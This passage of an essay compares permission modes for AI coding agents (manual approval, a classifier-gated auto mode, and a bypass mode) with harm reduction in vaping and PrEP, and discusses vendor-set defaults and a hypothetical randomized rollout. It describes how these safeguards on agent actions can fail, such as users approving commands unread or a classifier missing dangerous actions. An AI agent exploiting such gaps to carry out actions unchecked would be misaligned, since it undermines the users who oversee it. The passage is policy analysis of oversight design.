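Manual review differs from abstaining from smoking and vaping, which carries no risk from either, because a person who approves commands without reading them has nearly as much risk as someone in bypass mode. When such a person switches to auto mode, they are more like a smoker taking up vaping than a non-smoker doing so. PrEP is a better guide here, because many of the men who gave up condoms had used them inconsistently and were better protected afterwards. The equivalent of an abstainer is someone who wouldn't have used an agent at all, or who reviews every action carefully.

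A smoker may need years and several attempts to quit, while a developer can leave bypass mode with a keystroke and return just as easily. We therefore can't use nicotine dependence to predict how long people will stay in either mode. The software can also change overnight. If Anthropic releases a classifier that misses fewer dangerous actions, everyone in auto mode benefits at once, but a bad update would reach them equally fast. Cochrane already has to ask whether its older trials apply to newer e-cigarettes, and a two-year study of auto mode could be out of date before it finished.

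The company that sells an agent also chooses its default permission mode, so it can move most users who review actions manually to a middle setting in a single release. Health services offer e-cigarettes to smokers, not to all adults by default, and the worry about recruiting non-smokers mostly concerns marketing and curiosity. Governments can also tax vaping products or restrict who buys them, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor set their own permission modes and earn more when people use agents more.

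That control would also let the companies run a randomized experiment that public health researchers can't. It would be wrong to give e-cigarettes to randomly chosen teenagers who don't smoke, but Anthropic could have moved a random half of the users who reviewed actions manually to auto mode in August and compared the harm in the two groups.
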